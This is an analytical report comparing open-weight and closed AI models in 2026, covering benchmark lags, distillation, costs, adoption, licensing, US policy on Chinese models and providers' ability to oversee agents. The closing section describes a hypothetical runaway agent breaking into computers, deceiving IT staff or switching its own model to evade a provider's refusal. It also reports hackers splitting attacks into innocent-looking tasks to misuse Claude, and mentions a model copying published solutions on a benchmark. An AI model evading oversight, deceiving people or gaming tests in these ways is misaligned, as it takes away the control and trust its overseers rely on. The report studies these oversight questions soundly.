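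A revision of the Intelligence Index in October shows how much the choice of tests matters. Artificial Analysis replaced several tests so that private questions or answers made up 60% of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, which widened its gap to the leader from 3 points to 12. The private questions and answers can't account for all of this drop, because the new version also includes more science. Kimi did especially badly on Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent carries out research tasks, scoring 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

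### Longer lags on longer attacks

The cyber results include some long, unassisted work. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks that each test a narrow skill. AISI then gave the models a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

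We would expect to see this if open-weight models were weaker at sustained planning and execution than at single steps. AISI is cautious about that conclusion because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked some cyber knowledge or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI thinks its results slightly understate the open-weight models' abilities, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

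Developers also create some of the cyber lag on purpose. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and practice tasks for the published version of K3.1 Pro. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the problems in Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered software flaws, while the published version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so even the published version was a large advance.

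Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI found a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and that gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Single releases cause much of the change in the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. On the Intelligence Index, the gap was about 13 points in spring 2025, and Artificial Analysis put it at 6 in April 2026. It had widened to 12 by October, when K3.1 Pro reduced it to 3. Four days later, the gap returned to 12 under the new version of the index. A trend based on only a few of these points depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

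### Closed models that nobody outside can test

All of these measures count from when outsiders can first use or test a closed model, so they miss any time when only the firm's own staff had it. For example, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and did not release Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated ECI score, until 9 June.

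The difference can be large. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 with a lag of 175 days. If Anthropic already had that ability on 24 February, the true lag was 280 days. scaling01 warns that the version staff used in February may not have been the one Anthropic later described, so 280 days is an upper bound for this example.

Open-weight developers also test their models privately before publishing them, so part of the error in the measured lag cancels. If a closed firm keeps a model to itself for u days and an open-weight developer keeps an equally good one for v days, the capability lag is the measured lag plus u − v. The measured lag is too short only if closed firms wait longer, which seems likely for their most powerful models because they test these more heavily and sometimes restrict access. In November, for instance, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's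 *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

Backward-looking measures of the lag also leave out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The lag at 368 will be unknown until an open-weight model reaches that score, but the lag behind Fable 5 can now be estimated. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro had passed its score by 4 November, when K3.1 Pro's weights were released, so open-weight developers took at most 148 days to match Fable 5.

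### First place on one agent benchmark

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had solved 67% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than any other model it had tested. A claim circulated that month that an open-weight model had taken the lead, but strictly speaking, the model was still closed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* classed it as proprietary because its owner had promised to release the weights but did not do so until eight days later.

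Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in Moonshot's own tests. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives its score as 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi and Opus are less than one point apart, and changing the harness can move a score by much more than that. It's safest to call the two models level on this test, which is still a striking result for an open-weight model.

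Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 apparently does not extend to all coding work. Artificial Analysis uses nine tests in its new index, and six different models lead at least one of them. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also lead one each, which doesn't show that either is the best model overall. On FrontierCode 2.0, another test of coding agents, which is private and has graders decide whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, so Kimi apparently did no better than that.

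Evidence from ordinary use falls in between. The Agent Arena leaderboard uses signals from people's sessions with agents, such as complaints, corrections, failed commands and explicit confirmations that a job is done, to estimate how much better or worse each model does than average. On more than 17,500 long sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall. Its commands failed less often than average, an improvement on its predecessor, whose commands failed more often than average. K3.1 Pro ranked only fourth among open-weight models on confirmed success, the signal that most directly measures whether the work was finished.

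Tools seem to make up for some of what open-weight models lack. In Moonshot's figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K3.1 Pro scored 51.1% without tools, behind Opus 5.5 at 59.8%. With tools, it led 70.0% to 67.7%. OhmyNews reports a similar reversal between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the older Claude Opus 5. Since agents nearly always have tools, the scores with tools are more relevant here. However, web access can inflate such scores, as it did when a model copied published solutions from GitHub.

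Kimi's first place therefore shows that an open-weight developer can lead in one kind of agent work, tasks whose results a program can check. Judging by private tests and real sessions, though, the model is probably not the most dependable agent.

### Published research

Open-weight developers can follow closely in part because they don't have to discover everything for themselves. With Kimi K3, Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including fast code for the model's attention layers and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Z.ai or DeepSeek can adopt any of this without repeating the research. Even a closed release helps other developers by showing that something is possible and giving them a score to aim at.

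But publication helps followers more than it helps leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic can read Moonshot's report as easily as DeepSeek can, and they don't have to publish their own discoveries in return. If Moonshot is the first to find and use a better training method, its lead lasts until its rivals have read the report and trained a new model, which may take only a few months. A closed firm that makes the same discovery can keep its lead until somebody leaves the company or works out the method independently. Published research should therefore keep open models from falling far behind, but it should also shorten any lead they gain.

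### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For an agent, it might work like this:

1. The developer sends many tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and records its answers or its complete runs with tools.
2. A program or another model throws out the failures.
3. The developer trains its own model, the student, to produce the same tokens.

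In the last step, the student's weights change so as to reduce

−Σ log q(y_t),

where q(y_t) is the probability the student gave to the t-th token of the teacher's text. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can do better, because the teacher also assigns a probability to every token it might have written but didn't. Some people also use the word for a looser method in which the stronger model only grades the weaker one's attempts.

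Anthropic has said several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, according to scaling01. The Decoder reads Kimi K3's uneven results as another possible sign of distillation. K3 was close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but far behind in mathematics and cyber work. Distillation could explain this gap if K3 was trained on only some kinds of answers from another model, but so could a developer putting most of its own effort into coding and office work, so the evidence is weak. Defenders of open weights, including a growing number of Americans, reply that training on another model's outputs is legitimate.

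The evidence supports saying that distillation has helped, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration and found that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since some time between August and October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate of distillation's effect, and lists other explanations. Catching up is easier than going first, and developers can train towards the kinds of task in a well-known index. Also, the Chinese laboratories scaling01 chose were the two fastest-growing, and their bets may have succeeded.

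A student model could overtake its teacher in a limited way. If the teacher solves a kind of task 70% of the time and the student learns only from the successes, the student may become more consistent at it than the teacher. A student with several teachers could also combine their strengths. If it matched the best coder at coding and the best researcher at research, its average across the two skills would be higher than either teacher's.

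Distillation can't easily produce a new ability first, because a teacher model must already have that ability and outsiders must be able to use the model. Collecting the outputs, training on them and testing the result also takes time. K3.1 Pro went on sale only 52 days after Fable 5.1 was released, so Fable 5.1 was probably not the main source of Kimi's ability, even if older Claude models played some part. Closed firms can lengthen the delay by keeping their best models private.

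### Spending on post-training

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it rewards a model for doing the task, not for matching someone else's answer. K3.1 Pro is the best recent example. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of that model. IT之家 reports that Moonshot ran a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work and replaced some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less compute for long texts.

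The gains after three months were large. K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the old Intelligence Index. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, it gained 312 Elo points, which means graders should prefer its work to K3's about 86% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 65.7%, up from K3's 13%, according to kv.by. These results compare one developer's model before and after more training on the same base, so they are better evidence for the value of post-training than any comparison between firms.

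They also show that open-weight developers need less computing power than expected. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used in training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training, in FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
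| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the computation. It roughly matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computation. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap, but the ratios are too large for these uncertainties to reverse the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 achieved similar scores with much less computation. Followers can save a lot of computation by skipping failed experiments and using methods already known to work.

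A leader can't save in that way, because it has to run the failed experiments itself. A closed firm can also copy Moonshot's approach and spend more on it. Post-training could therefore give an open-weight developer the lead on a particular kind of task, if it builds better practice tasks than its rivals or concentrates on something they have neglected. Command-line work in October may have been an example. A lead across most kinds of work would be harder to get and keep.

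scaling01 tried extending the trends. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, they would never catch up. A forecast that depends this much on the index deserves little weight, particularly since a revision moved the gap by nine points in a day.

scaling01 also argued in July that the race looked close only because American firms were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that talk of catching up would stop once people saw them. That was half right. K3.1 Pro drew level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index in 64 days. On the newer Intelligence Index it started 12 points behind the leader, and Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65 in November.

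### Firms that publish and firms that stop

The open-weight models at the top of these tables come from companies. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek made most of the recent leaders, Amazon made the best American one, and Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu have published others. No volunteer community trained any of them from scratch. So whether open-weight models lead or follow depends partly on what a few boards and founders decide to release.

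A developer's choice of which models to release openly can affect how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In August 2025, OpenAI could have brought them level by publishing the weights of GPT-5, but it chose to publish a weaker model. It released gpt-oss-120b with open weights on 5 August and GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 13 times as much computation as gpt-oss-120b and scored nine points higher.

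Firms also change their minds about releasing weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 was one of the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier, but Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service when it launched the model in April 2026. In August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would be a first for its most powerful line of models. Three months later it launched a preview of Qwen4-Max with no plan to release the weights. According to OhmyNews, Alibaba also didn't disclose the model's size or benchmark scores, and sold access only through a monthly subscription tied to its own coding and office products.

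A plausible explanation is that publishing a model's weights suits a follower better than a leader. A company with few customers gives away its model to attract attention and developers, and earns money from hosting or related services. Tencent, for example, published a preview of its Hy4 model under a permissive licence and promised the weights of the full version, and it sells cloud services alongside the model. A company with the best model has more to lose by handing it to competitors. If this is right, an open-weight developer that took a clear lead would be tempted to keep its next model's weights private, and the leading model would then be closed even though no competitor had overtaken the developer.

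Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is some evidence against this. The company published the model on the promised date, even though it was level with the best closed models on Terminal-Bench. But Moonshot had put the model on sale 12 days earlier, and it published the model with the cyber material removed. We can't infer from this one decision what the company would do with a model that led by six months.

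Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. If every firm stopped publishing weights tomorrow, communities could keep training and adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro for years, but the lag Raschka describes would grow with each new closed model.

### Training without a company

Alternatively, many independent participants could train a model together over the internet. Open development would then not depend on any one firm's decision, and this form of it comes closest to a network nobody owns.

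The main technical obstacle is communication. In an ordinary training run, each machine uses its share of the data to compute how every weight should change, and the machines average these changes before taking the next step. For a model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, that means exchanging about 144 gigabytes per step. Data centres have special cables for this, but over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a single exchange would take more than three hours, and a run needs many thousands of them.

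Researchers reduce communication in two ways. Each participant takes many steps alone, then sends only the total change in its weights, and the network averages these changes. Participants can also compress what they send by dropping the smallest changes and rounding the rest. If they exchange changes every 30 steps instead of after every step, and compress each message a hundredfold, traffic falls by a factor of 3,000 and each exchange takes about two minutes instead of three hours. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and compression discards some information, so the model may learn a little less from the same data.

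Covenant-72B, from 2026, is one of the largest models that independent participants have trained like this. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 12 times as much training compute, GPT-5 about 140 times and Grok 4 about 1,000 times. All three are older models, and the current leaders probably used more. A network would need to grow at least tenfold just to match the compute a Chinese start-up used for Kimi K2.5, which was behind the frontier when it appeared.

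In the simplest form of this method, every participant holds a full copy of the model and the extra numbers that training requires, which together take roughly 16 bytes per parameter. A 72-billion-parameter model therefore needs more than a terabyte of fast memory, so each participant needs a server with several specialised chips, and volunteers with laptops could not take part. Splitting the model between participants reduces the memory each one needs but brings back much of the communication.

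Reinforcement learning suits a scattered network better. Participants can run an agent on practice tasks independently and send back only the text of each attempt and its reward, which is tiny compared with a set of weights. They still need to run the model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. Many universities and small firms could run a mid-sized model, though. In the near term, such a network is more likely to improve a model that a company has already published than to train a rival to the leading closed models from scratch.

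## How openness changes who can use capable agents

Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but very few people own a computer that can run it. Most users of such large models pay a provider to run them, so they benefit from openness mainly through lower prices and a wider choice of providers.

### The hardware behind a download

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up

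2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Many accelerators, the chips that data centres use to run AI models, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 of them. That leaves 40 gigabytes across all 18 chips for working memory, which has to hold the model's record of every conversation in progress. The real files are also larger than this sum suggests. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download of Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, at 1.56 terabytes, enough to need 20 accelerators.

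K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 27 but doesn't reduce the memory needed by much, because the next token may need different weights. An owner could keep most of the weights on a disk and load them as needed, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens per job would then be very slow.

A machine this size pays for itself only if it is in heavy use. Suppose 20 accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, or $28,800 for a 30-day month. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. At those prices, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 20,000 costs $2.20, so $28,800 would buy about 13,000 jobs, or more than 400 a day for the month. A large company may have that much work for an agent, but an individual doesn't.

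Smaller models fit on ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. But on 2 December 2026, Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B a score of 11 on its Intelligence Index, the highest for any open-weight model that uses fewer than 4 billion weights per token, while GPT-6 Astra scores 57. This gap is consistent with Epoch AI's finding, because larger models also fit on consumer cards and the best models of a year ago would also score well below 57. Small models also have trouble saving notes and requesting tools, which makes them weak agents.

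Small open models can do very well on one narrow job. Pravda.ru's *Canva выкинула дорогие чипы Nvidia в мусорку* describes how the design company Canva trained Qwen3.5-4B to check hundreds of thousands of images a day against more than 30 criteria. Running it on rented chips instead of paying per token for a closed model cut the cost by about 85%, from roughly $600,000 to $90,000. The median response time fell from 3.5 seconds to 240 milliseconds. Checking images doesn't require long planning, though, so Canva's savings are limited evidence about general agents.

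### The price of a finished task

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) accounts for this by publishing the average cost of one task on its index. The table gives figures from July 2026, with one from Willison for a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash released at the end of that month.

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
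|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 50 | about $0.03 |

Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Kimi K3 cost a third as much as Fable 5 but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched GLM-5.2 for less money. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, by far the cheapest model at this level, has open weights. It cost about a seventh as much as Luna and scored only a point lower.

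Someone who wanted a high score cheaply at the end of 2026 would often have chosen a closed model. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost from $0.82 to $3.26 per task, depending on how long it reasoned, according to Artificial Analysis. Moonshot then priced K3.1 Pro's tokens a third below K3's, which would lower the cost per task from 94 cents to 63 if both models used the same number of tokens. But in November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had taken most of the places on the cost frontier, meaning that for most scores no other model did as well for less.

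All of these figures are for attempts, and some attempts fail. If an attempt costs c, a person's check of the result costs h, and the agent succeeds with probability θ each time, then one good result costs on average

(c + h) / θ.

In an invented example, a cheap agent costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $1.50 and succeeds 85% of the time. Without checking, a good result costs an average of $0.50 from the cheap agent and $1.76 from the expensive one. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, a good result costs $8.83 from the cheap agent and $7.65 from the expensive one. The expensive agent is the better buy once a check costs more than about $2.58, and checking most office work costs more than that. The cheapest models therefore suit work that a program can verify, such as code with good tests.

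The choice of harness can affect cost as much as the choice of model. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, moving GPT-6 Astra from DeepSeek's harness to Pi cut the cost per solved task by about 80%. Pi is free for both companies and hobbyists, so anyone who knows about this saving can get it.

### Many trials, fewer products

*Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports the best survey of who uses open models. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications.

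| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who have them in a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Users who have them in production | 51% | 63% |
| In production, smallest to largest companies | 53–57% throughout | 54% to 73% |

Half of the developers use both kinds. Multiplying the first row by the third shows that about 40% of all the developers run an open model in production and 45% run a closed one, a smaller difference than the 12-point gap suggests. The last row shows that in businesses with 2 to 50 employees, developers get open models into production about as often as closed ones, and the gap comes from large companies.

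SlashData argues that the flat figure for open models means companies can't solve the problem with money and staff. Developers mostly complained about deployment, scaling and maintenance, and seldom about the models' performance. Mozilla reaches the same conclusion in its *State of Open Source AI* report, saying that open models lack mature tools and support. This is plausible, but large companies may also choose closed models for the contracts and support that come with them. Developers can also try open models for free, so more of their trials may never have been intended to lead to a product. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

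Other counts depend on whom they include. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens its American users requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, but also everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in the same month that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, except in some highly regulated industries. Several executives told Kulp they were experimenting with these models, mainly because of their AI bills.

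### What a hosted service adds

A developer at Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, explains one reason why trials stall in *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not*. The developer's agent, Octonous, ran on an Anthropic model, and the article describes what happens when someone points it at a strong open model instead. Ordinary chat works immediately. Then other things fail:

- The service has no web search, so the agent answers from old training data without sources.
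- It has nowhere to store an uploaded file.
- It can't run code, so a request to analyse a spreadsheet fails even if the file arrives.
- Tool requests come in a slightly different format, which the agent's display can't read.
- Nothing shortens a long conversation, and the agent can no longer tell the user what a run cost.

The agent also loses its arrangements for prompt caching, in which the service stores and reuses its processing of earlier text. Losing them is expensive because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the agent sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $5.10, compared with about $0.69 if cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the price.

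Some open models also have their own requirements. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning included at every turn, along with its answers and tool requests. A harness that discards the reasoning to save space gives K3 input that differs from its training data.

Open models are still usable despite these gaps. A coding agent on a programmer's own computer already has files and a place to run commands, so it is less affected than a web product like Octonous. Other developers can also share the missing tools. Mozilla.ai publishes an open-source program called Otari that supplies search, file uploads and a sandbox for code. Mozilla.ai also sells a hosted version, which gives it a reason to stress the missing tools and play down the gap in model quality. The article's claim that model quality is no longer the problem doesn't fit open models' longer lags on private tests and long tasks.

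### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, why they used Chinese open-weight models. All three said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to Uren. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the limited flexibility of proprietary ones.

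The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the trend with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone equipment. American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen make several objections to Chinese models:

- A model may behave badly in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.
- Companies can adapt and rename a model, so its origin is hard to trace and replacing it may take months.
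- China may tighten licences or hold back its best models once companies depend on them.
- Chinese developers have used fake accounts to train on the outputs of American models.
- Published weights give attackers powerful cyber tools. In South Korea, an attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several banks.

Uren calls the first objection "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have hidden faults. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that the model's files haven't changed, and uses several overlapping safeguards. Checking the files would catch tampering after release, but not a fault that the developer trained into the model. Treating every action as untrusted protects against both, although this is easier for a customer-service agent with three permitted actions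 than for one with access to a whole computer.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version whatever China decides, so it depends on the developer mainly for the next version. Switching to another model can be as easy as changing a setting, but it is much harder for a company like Anysphere, which would have to repeat its training on a different base model.

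Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* replies that worries about cyber attacks apply to AI in general and that limiting open models would damage innovation. In August, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quoted Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, as saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used." The Cato Institute's reply doesn't address who can correct or withdraw a model after its release, which is the most important difference here.

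The two sides agree more about the remedy. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to closed American models for training. Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report, since the American alternatives were not as good. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen had conceded the practical case for open weights, recognising that Chinese models can offer lower costs, more customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers.

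### What the licences allow

Downloadable models also come with licences, and Moonshot's have become stricter. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, required only products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence adds a condition for companies that sell access to models: if such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The limit counts all of the company's revenue, not only revenue from K3, so it covers almost every large cloud provider. K3.1 Pro's licence has both conditions.

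Individuals and small firms will never reach these limits, but the limits may affect what they pay. When anyone can host a model, hosting companies compete on price. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day Moonshot released its weights, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. The agreements may explain this, or K3 may be expensive to run.

Other developers use less restrictive licences. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence approved by the Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its definition for AI also requires code and detailed information about the training data. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's report provides that information, according to Tom's Hardware. The missing information matters to a university studying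 why a model fails, though hardly to someone who only wants to run an agent.

### Who gains

One view is that openness spreads capable agents widely. Another is that it mostly benefits firms that already own computing power or have customers. Mozilla's figures give some support to both. Open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, each unit of use brings in about 12 times as much for closed models:

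(96% ÷ 67%) / (4% ÷ 33%) ≈ 12.

Part of that difference reflects harder work done for richer customers, and companies that run models themselves don't pay anyone for them. Still, users of open models evidently keep most of the benefit because they pay so little.

Open models also benefit the companies that host them. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks AI, whose customers include Uber and Shopify, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026. Its co-founder Chenyu Zhao says a new product can start on an expensive model. With 10,000 to 100,000 users, he says, the bill may reach $10,000 to $100,000 a month, and adapting a cheaper model becomes worthwhile. Companies with many customers therefore have the most to gain from adapting a model. Renting an open model doesn't guarantee privacy. Fireworks disclosed two security breaches in the autumn that exposed data from customers including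 Notion and Uber.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it's uncertain whether Chinese developers can build a lasting business on open weights, and the House chairmen believe that the leading ones are running at heavy losses with state support. If so, future models may be priced higher than today's.

The evidence that openness gives individuals cheap access to agents is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them independent. A person can rent DeepSeek V4 Flash for about three cents a task, or run a weaker model privately at home. Closed firms also sell cheap models, so low prices are not all due to openness. Small firms benefit more clearly because they use open models in production about as often as closed ones and can train a small model for a single job. However, they will rarely have enough work to justify running the largest models themselves.

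Evidence about poorer countries is thin. The regions with the highest open-model use, Greater China and East Asia (89% of developers), include some of the world's richest economies and the main developers of open models. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical data. With open weights, a hospital or ministry in one of them can run a model inside the country, if it has the machines and the people to run them. When the Linux Foundation (2025) surveyed organisations about national AI projects, 35% named a shortage of technical expertise as a main obstacle to adopting open-source AI. A country without its own data centres will usually have to rent the model from abroad, so open weights will not help it keep its data at home.

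## How openness changes who can watch, steer or stop agents

A company that rents out a model can also refuse to run it. In a reply to Herd's 2023 post about AutoGPT, one commenter described this as a safeguard. The commenter imagined a later version of the program breaking into a supercomputer cluster, or tricking IT staff by email, while pursuing some other goal. The agent would need the model to choose every step, so OpenAI could stop it by rejecting its requests, unless the agent could also break into OpenAI. The developer could not stop an agent running on a downloaded model this way. The commenter also hoped that an early, stoppable disaster might frighten governments into taking the larger risks seriously.

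### What a refusal stops

When a provider refuses a request, the agent loses its model but keeps everything else. An OpenClaw user can switch to another company's model and continue with the same notes and logins. An agent with permission to edit its own settings might be able to make the switch itself.

To stop a runaway agent, every provider with a good enough model has to refuse it. Seven companies offered Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights. If each had a 90% chance of noticing a dangerous agent and turning it away, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would do so is 0.9^7, or 48%. Providers could raise that chance by warning one another, but they still could not stop someone running the weights privately. A model of K3's size needs about 20 data-centre chips, though, so a runaway agent could not easily hide on an ordinary computer.

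Cutting off an agent's access to the best closed model is most useful for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, because the agent then has to use a weaker model. According to the estimates in the section on open-weight models, this advantage lasts about two to ten months for any given ability.

Users changed provider quickly when Anthropic blocked some outside harnesses in January 2026. OpenCode was among those blocked, and within about a day its developers had released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026). OpenAI had no reason to turn these users away, because they were paying customers in a dispute over terms. It would presumably treat an agent attacking a supercomputer differently, if it recognised the agent.

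Even a provider monitoring its own service can be slow to recognise misuse. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) describes a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. They split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and presented the work to Claude as legitimate. Anthropic became suspicious in September 2025, after the agent had begun making thousands of requests, often several per second. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims. A small number of the attacks had succeeded. Control of the service allowed Anthropic to limit the damage and gather evidence it could share with the authorities. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have seen those requests.

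### Who can do what in three arrangements

| | Closed system | Open harness calling a closed model | Fully open agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| See misuse | The provider | The provider sees what the harness sends; the operator sees the rest | The operator, and the hosting company if there is one |
| Change behaviour | The provider; users only within its settings | The provider changes the model, the operator the harness | Anyone can change their own copy of either |
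| Withdraw access | The provider | The provider can withdraw the model; nobody can withdraw the harness | A hosting company can stop serving it; nobody can recall a private copy |
| Repair a fault | The provider, for everyone at once | The provider repairs the model; anyone can repair the harness | Anyone with the skill, but each operator must install the repair |

Under the middle arrangement, the provider sees only part of what an agent does. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team gave this as one reason for the January block. According to PiunikaWeb, he said that harnesses posing as Claude Code produced unusual traffic without the usual telemetry (usage data that a program sends back to its maker), making faults and excessive use harder to trace.

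Fixes also reach users differently in open and closed systems. Anthropic can correct a fault on its servers overnight without its customers doing anything. OpenClaw's users, who numbered about three million a month in April 2026, have to install updates themselves. If one in ten puts off an update, about 300,000 agents keep the fault. But users of a closed system must wait for its owner to fix a problem, and may never learn that it existed.

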